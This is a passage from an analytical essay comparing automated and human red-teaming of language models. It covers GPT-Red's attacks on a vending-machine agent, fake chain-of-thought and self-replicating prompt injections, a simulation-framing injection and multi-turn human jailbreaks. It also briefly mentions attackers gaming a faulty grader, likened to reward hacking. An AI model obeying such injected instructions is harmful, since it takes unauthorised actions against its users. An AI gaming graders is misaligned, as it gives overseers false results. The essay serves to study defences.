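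GPT-Red has been tested on a working system, the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The test covered only one system, and no human red team attempted the same tasks.

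### Why a 0.05% failure rate says little about other attackers

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red. According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks in a message sent straight to the model. But GPT-Red wrote both the training and the test attacks, so the result mainly shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red.

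Wallace and colleagues also report harder tests, where GPT-5.6 failed more often:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the replica of the contest | Under 4% |
| Strong attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks and new settings that OpenAI held out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |

The last row partly reflects how the researchers chose the attacks. For one of its tests, they held out the half of GPT-Red's attacks that had worked most often and trained GPT-5.6 on the other half. They also warn that grading errors and ambiguous tasks can keep any model from a perfect score. Even so, the failure rates of 11% or more on held-out tests are a better guide than the 0.05% rate to how GPT-5.6 might handle an unfamiliar attacker.

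The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed, and that this adds up over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. At 0.05% per attempt, that chance would be 5%.

A new attacker could do much more damage than GPT-Red even if most of its attacks were no better. Suppose that 90% of its attacks resemble GPT-Red's and succeed 0.05% of the time, while the other 10% use an unfamiliar technique and succeed 20% of the time. Its overall success rate is about 2%, roughly 40 times GPT-Red's, and nearly all its successes come from the unfamiliar technique.

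The order of training also favoured the defender. GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so it could not learn the new model's weaknesses. A fairer test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6, or give skilled people time to study it.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on human-written attacks by replaying those from the contest. None worked, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. But the contestants wrote them for older models and had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6. A model that resists every attack in a fixed collection may still be vulnerable to people who adapt their attacks.

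### Earlier comparisons

The Scale AI study is Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. In 2024, they tested four defences, all applied to a small Llama 3 model, on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Experienced red teamers had up to 30 minutes for each request and could hold a conversation with the model. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second person started from scratch, and sometimes a third. These are the shares of requests on which each side succeeded:

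| Defence | People | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

(The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers, who used a different setup.)

People did better against every defence, even though two of the automated attacks could use the model's internal calculations. But the automated attacks could send only one message, while people could build up to a request over several turns. Li and colleagues therefore urge caution, because the study can't separate human skill from the advantage of a longer conversation. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several turns, because its code was not yet available. Later automated attackers such as DialTree also hold conversations, so the gap could be much smaller today.

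The results also suggest that ranking defences by their performance against automated attacks can put them in the wrong order. CYGNET withstood automated attacks better than RR did, but people broke it more often than they broke RR.

Seven of the researchers' colleagues in the security industry reached the opposite result the next year, though with a different meaning of "automated".

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the security company Dreadnode, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on the company's training site, where users try to extract secrets from protected models or get round their rules. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who typed every attempt by hand.

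Here, "automated" means that a person wrote a program to send the attacks. The program might try thousands of variations, but someone had usually chosen the approach, so the comparison is between people who used scripts and people who didn't.

Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. This gap results partly from the definitions, because the researchers initially labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual. Somebody who gave up after three tries therefore counted as a manual failure. Users chose their own methods, and those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or determined. But people tended to write scripts for harder challenges, which would make automation look worse than it is.

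One strength of the study is that users proved success by submitting a secret code, so the success rates don't depend on a judge's opinion of whether a response was harmful.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Automated attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario they attacked, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

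Automated attacks and human red teamers both broke the defences in a study by Nasr and colleagues, so the study doesn't show which was better. Against a defence called Spotlighting, for example, an automated search succeeded over 95% of the time and people produced 265 successful attacks, but these figures can't be compared without knowing how many attempts people made. Nasr and colleagues still considered people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, and said expert humans routinely outperformed existing automated methods. They also checked the attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

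OpenAI's is the only one of these four comparisons in which a fully automated attacker clearly outscored people. It covers one kind of attack on one model and provides the least information about how the human score was obtained.

### What automated attackers find

OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, the fake chain of thought. The injected text imitates the reasoning that many models write before they act, and the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. The strongest versions of the attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time.

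Human contestants in the Gray Swan contest used fake chain of thought, an attack that GPT-Red also found. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contestants' attacks into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of 13,878 attacks. Wallace and colleagues say that the attack was new when GPT-Red found it and that other researchers discovered it at about the same time. They don't give a date, so we can't tell from the published record whether people or GPT-Red found it first.

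GPT-Red may have developed the idea much further, but the two success rates don't prove it. The 95% rate is for attacks by a version of the attacker that specialised in this technique, while the 4.3% rate includes contestants' failed experiments against all 13 models.

A second discovery came in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red had produced injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI compared them to a computer worm and saw no effects outside its simulations. Researchers had already described such attacks in 2024, but finding them automatically lets a developer train against them before anyone uses them on a real system.

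GPT-Red also searches more systematically than most people would. In one exercise, it had to discover a secret PIN, much like the help-desk example at the start. It learned to divide the possible PINs into groups, work out which group contained the right one, and repeat until only one PIN was left. If each answer halves the possibilities, 14 answers are enough to identify any four-digit PIN. In another exercise, it wrote a short program that tested five versions of an attack five times each, then used the results to choose which to submit.

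Some automated findings reflect faults in the grading. One test told the target not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a fixed rule checked the response. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the rule counted the response as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. The behavior resembles the reward hacking that Padmakumar and colleagues saw when a fixed detector supplied the reward. A developer who counted these successes as security weaknesses would overestimate what the attacker had found.

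### What people find

In the contest's most widely effective attack, one contestant presented the agent's whole situation as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the injected instructions seemed to come from whoever was running the simulation. Nearly identical versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

People can also change their approach partway through a conversation. In an example from Li and colleagues, a red teamer wanted a model to claim that cigarettes are healthy. They first asked it to explain accurately why cigarettes are harmful, then used a game to get it to reverse everything it had said. The first request was harmless, and the second would not have made sense without it.

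Mulla and colleagues give a similar example from their site. A user got a model to reveal a secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a riddle, while an automated session on another challenge needed 614 attempts, most of them small variations on one idea. These hand-picked examples aren't a fair test, but they illustrate why people were often faster when they succeeded. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes. The difference is partly because people don't write scripts for challenges they have already solved by hand.

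Human red teamers also repeat themselves. One contestant wrote all 63 successful versions of the simulation attack in the sample, and three other common templates each came from a single person. A large human contest can therefore produce thousands of successful attacks from far fewer ideas.

The comparisons don't test people's ability to decide what to test, which may be the most useful human contribution. In the contest and OpenAI's replica, the organisers had already chosen the agent's task, the place for the injection and the harmful action. An attacker that starts with a list of goals can't show that the list is missing something. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes outside testers as particularly valuable when a model gains a new ability, such as editing part of an image or running code, because nobody yet knows what a good automated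 test would measure. The testers' findings can then become the basis for one.

### Where neither side has tested enough

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on conversations with several turns, attacks that use images, and jailbreaks that seek prohibited content. The contest didn't test conversations with several turns, because each attacker had one injection and the agent had one turn to respond. OpenAI's win over people is therefore not evidence about the longer conversations in which Scale AI's red teamers did so well.

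GPT-Red can create images for its attacks, such as a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a web address to which the agent was supposed to send data. OpenAI hasn't compared these attacks with images made by people. The human contest included only eight scenarios in which an agent worked from screenshots.

Human and automated red teams both have difficulty with specialist subjects. Li and colleagues tested a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. The human red teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to break the model in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and let them choose which questions to work on. After 240 hours in total, they recovered the answers to 51.2% of the 43 questions. At least one of the six automated attacks succeeded on 25.6% of the questions.

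Human red teamers did better than the automated attacks, but they had more time and could use several turns. Their success rate in this test was lower than against every defence in the main test except RR, where it was about the same. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need specialist knowledge to recover highly technical information, but they did not test this with biologists.

### How much do the findings overlap?

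Success rates alone can't show whether people and machines find the same weaknesses. If each side succeeds on half of the requests, they may have succeeded on the same half, and one side adds nothing, or on opposite halves, and together they cover every request.

None of the four comparisons reports how often people and automated attacks succeeded on the same requests, but Li and colleagues' results put limits on this overlap. Against DERTA, people succeeded on 87.9% of requests, and at least one automated attack succeeded on 68.3%. These add up to 156.2%, so people and automated attacks must both have succeeded on at least 56.2% of requests. Automated attacks could have added at most the 12.1% on which people failed.

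The automated attacks succeeded on only 10% of requests against LAT, so they added at most 10 percentage points to the human success rate. The limit for RR is 8.3 points. So a developer who already had a good human red team in 2024 would have learned little about which requests were vulnerable by adding these six attacks.

The same calculation doesn't work for GPT-Red, because the 13% is probably not a share of scenarios. GPT-Red failed in 16% of scenarios, and the contestants may have succeeded in some of those. A list of the scenarios in which each side succeeded would show whether they did.

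A list of the failures found by human and automated red teams would not show whether they had used the same techniques. Two attackers might make an agent leak the same file, one by imitating its reasoning and the other by posing as an administrator. Fixing the first weakness would leave the second open. To measure overlap in technique, experts would have to group the attacks by how they worked, without knowing which came from people.

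### People are an imperfect standard

Human success rates depend heavily on who takes part. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity in the Gray Swan contest. On Dreadnode's site, 41% of users never solved a single challenge. An automated attacker could therefore beat the average participant by a wide margin and still find less than a small team of experts. Li and colleagues used experienced professionals, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release, and this experience may be another reason people did so well in that study.

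Human graders also disagree, as the annotators in *Who Judges Matters* did on about a third of their comparisons. Even at the 95% agreement in the "Coin Flip" audit, a difference of a few percentage points between the results of human and automated red teams could come from disagreement among the graders.

Disagreement among graders can't explain a gap as large as 84% to 13%, especially in scenarios where a fixed rule can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. Such disagreement matters more for jailbreaks, where someone has to decide whether a page of text would help an attacker.

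In Li and colleagues' main test, a human jailbreak counted only if the red teamer, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o all accepted it. Requiring all three to agree removes many false positives, but it can also exclude real jailbreaks, so the human success rates may be too low.

### The case for automation and the case for people

The main argument for automation is scale. OpenAI points out in its announcement that human exercises are slow to organise and can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model. An automated attacker can test every new version of a model, including versions that exist for only a few days during development. It can also keep going after hundreds of failures, when most people would have given up. There is now a strong case for routinely using automated attackers to test for prompt injections in known settings.

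People are still needed to look for problems that nobody has written down as a goal. They can also notice when an apparent success comes only from a fault in the grader, as with the request for an answer in Chinese. A model that has trained on one automated attacker's output also needs testing by someone who attacks differently. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red teams alongside GPT-Red.

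*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement because the field has no standard way to measure success. It compares automated red teaming with the earlier automation of content moderation, and warns that poorly designed automation could leave people fewer opportunities to develop expertise. If developers stop employing red teamers because an automated attacker scores higher on known tests, they may have nobody left who can design new ones.

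Many researchers recommend that people come up with new approaches and machines try variations on them. Mulla and colleagues do too, but their data don't show that this combination works better. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of the challenges they tried, while those who combined it with manual attempts solved 63.1%. The second group may have turned to scripts only after failing by hand, which would mean their challenges were harder. A fair test would randomly assign people to work alone, work with an automated attacker, or only review its results, and give each group the same budget.
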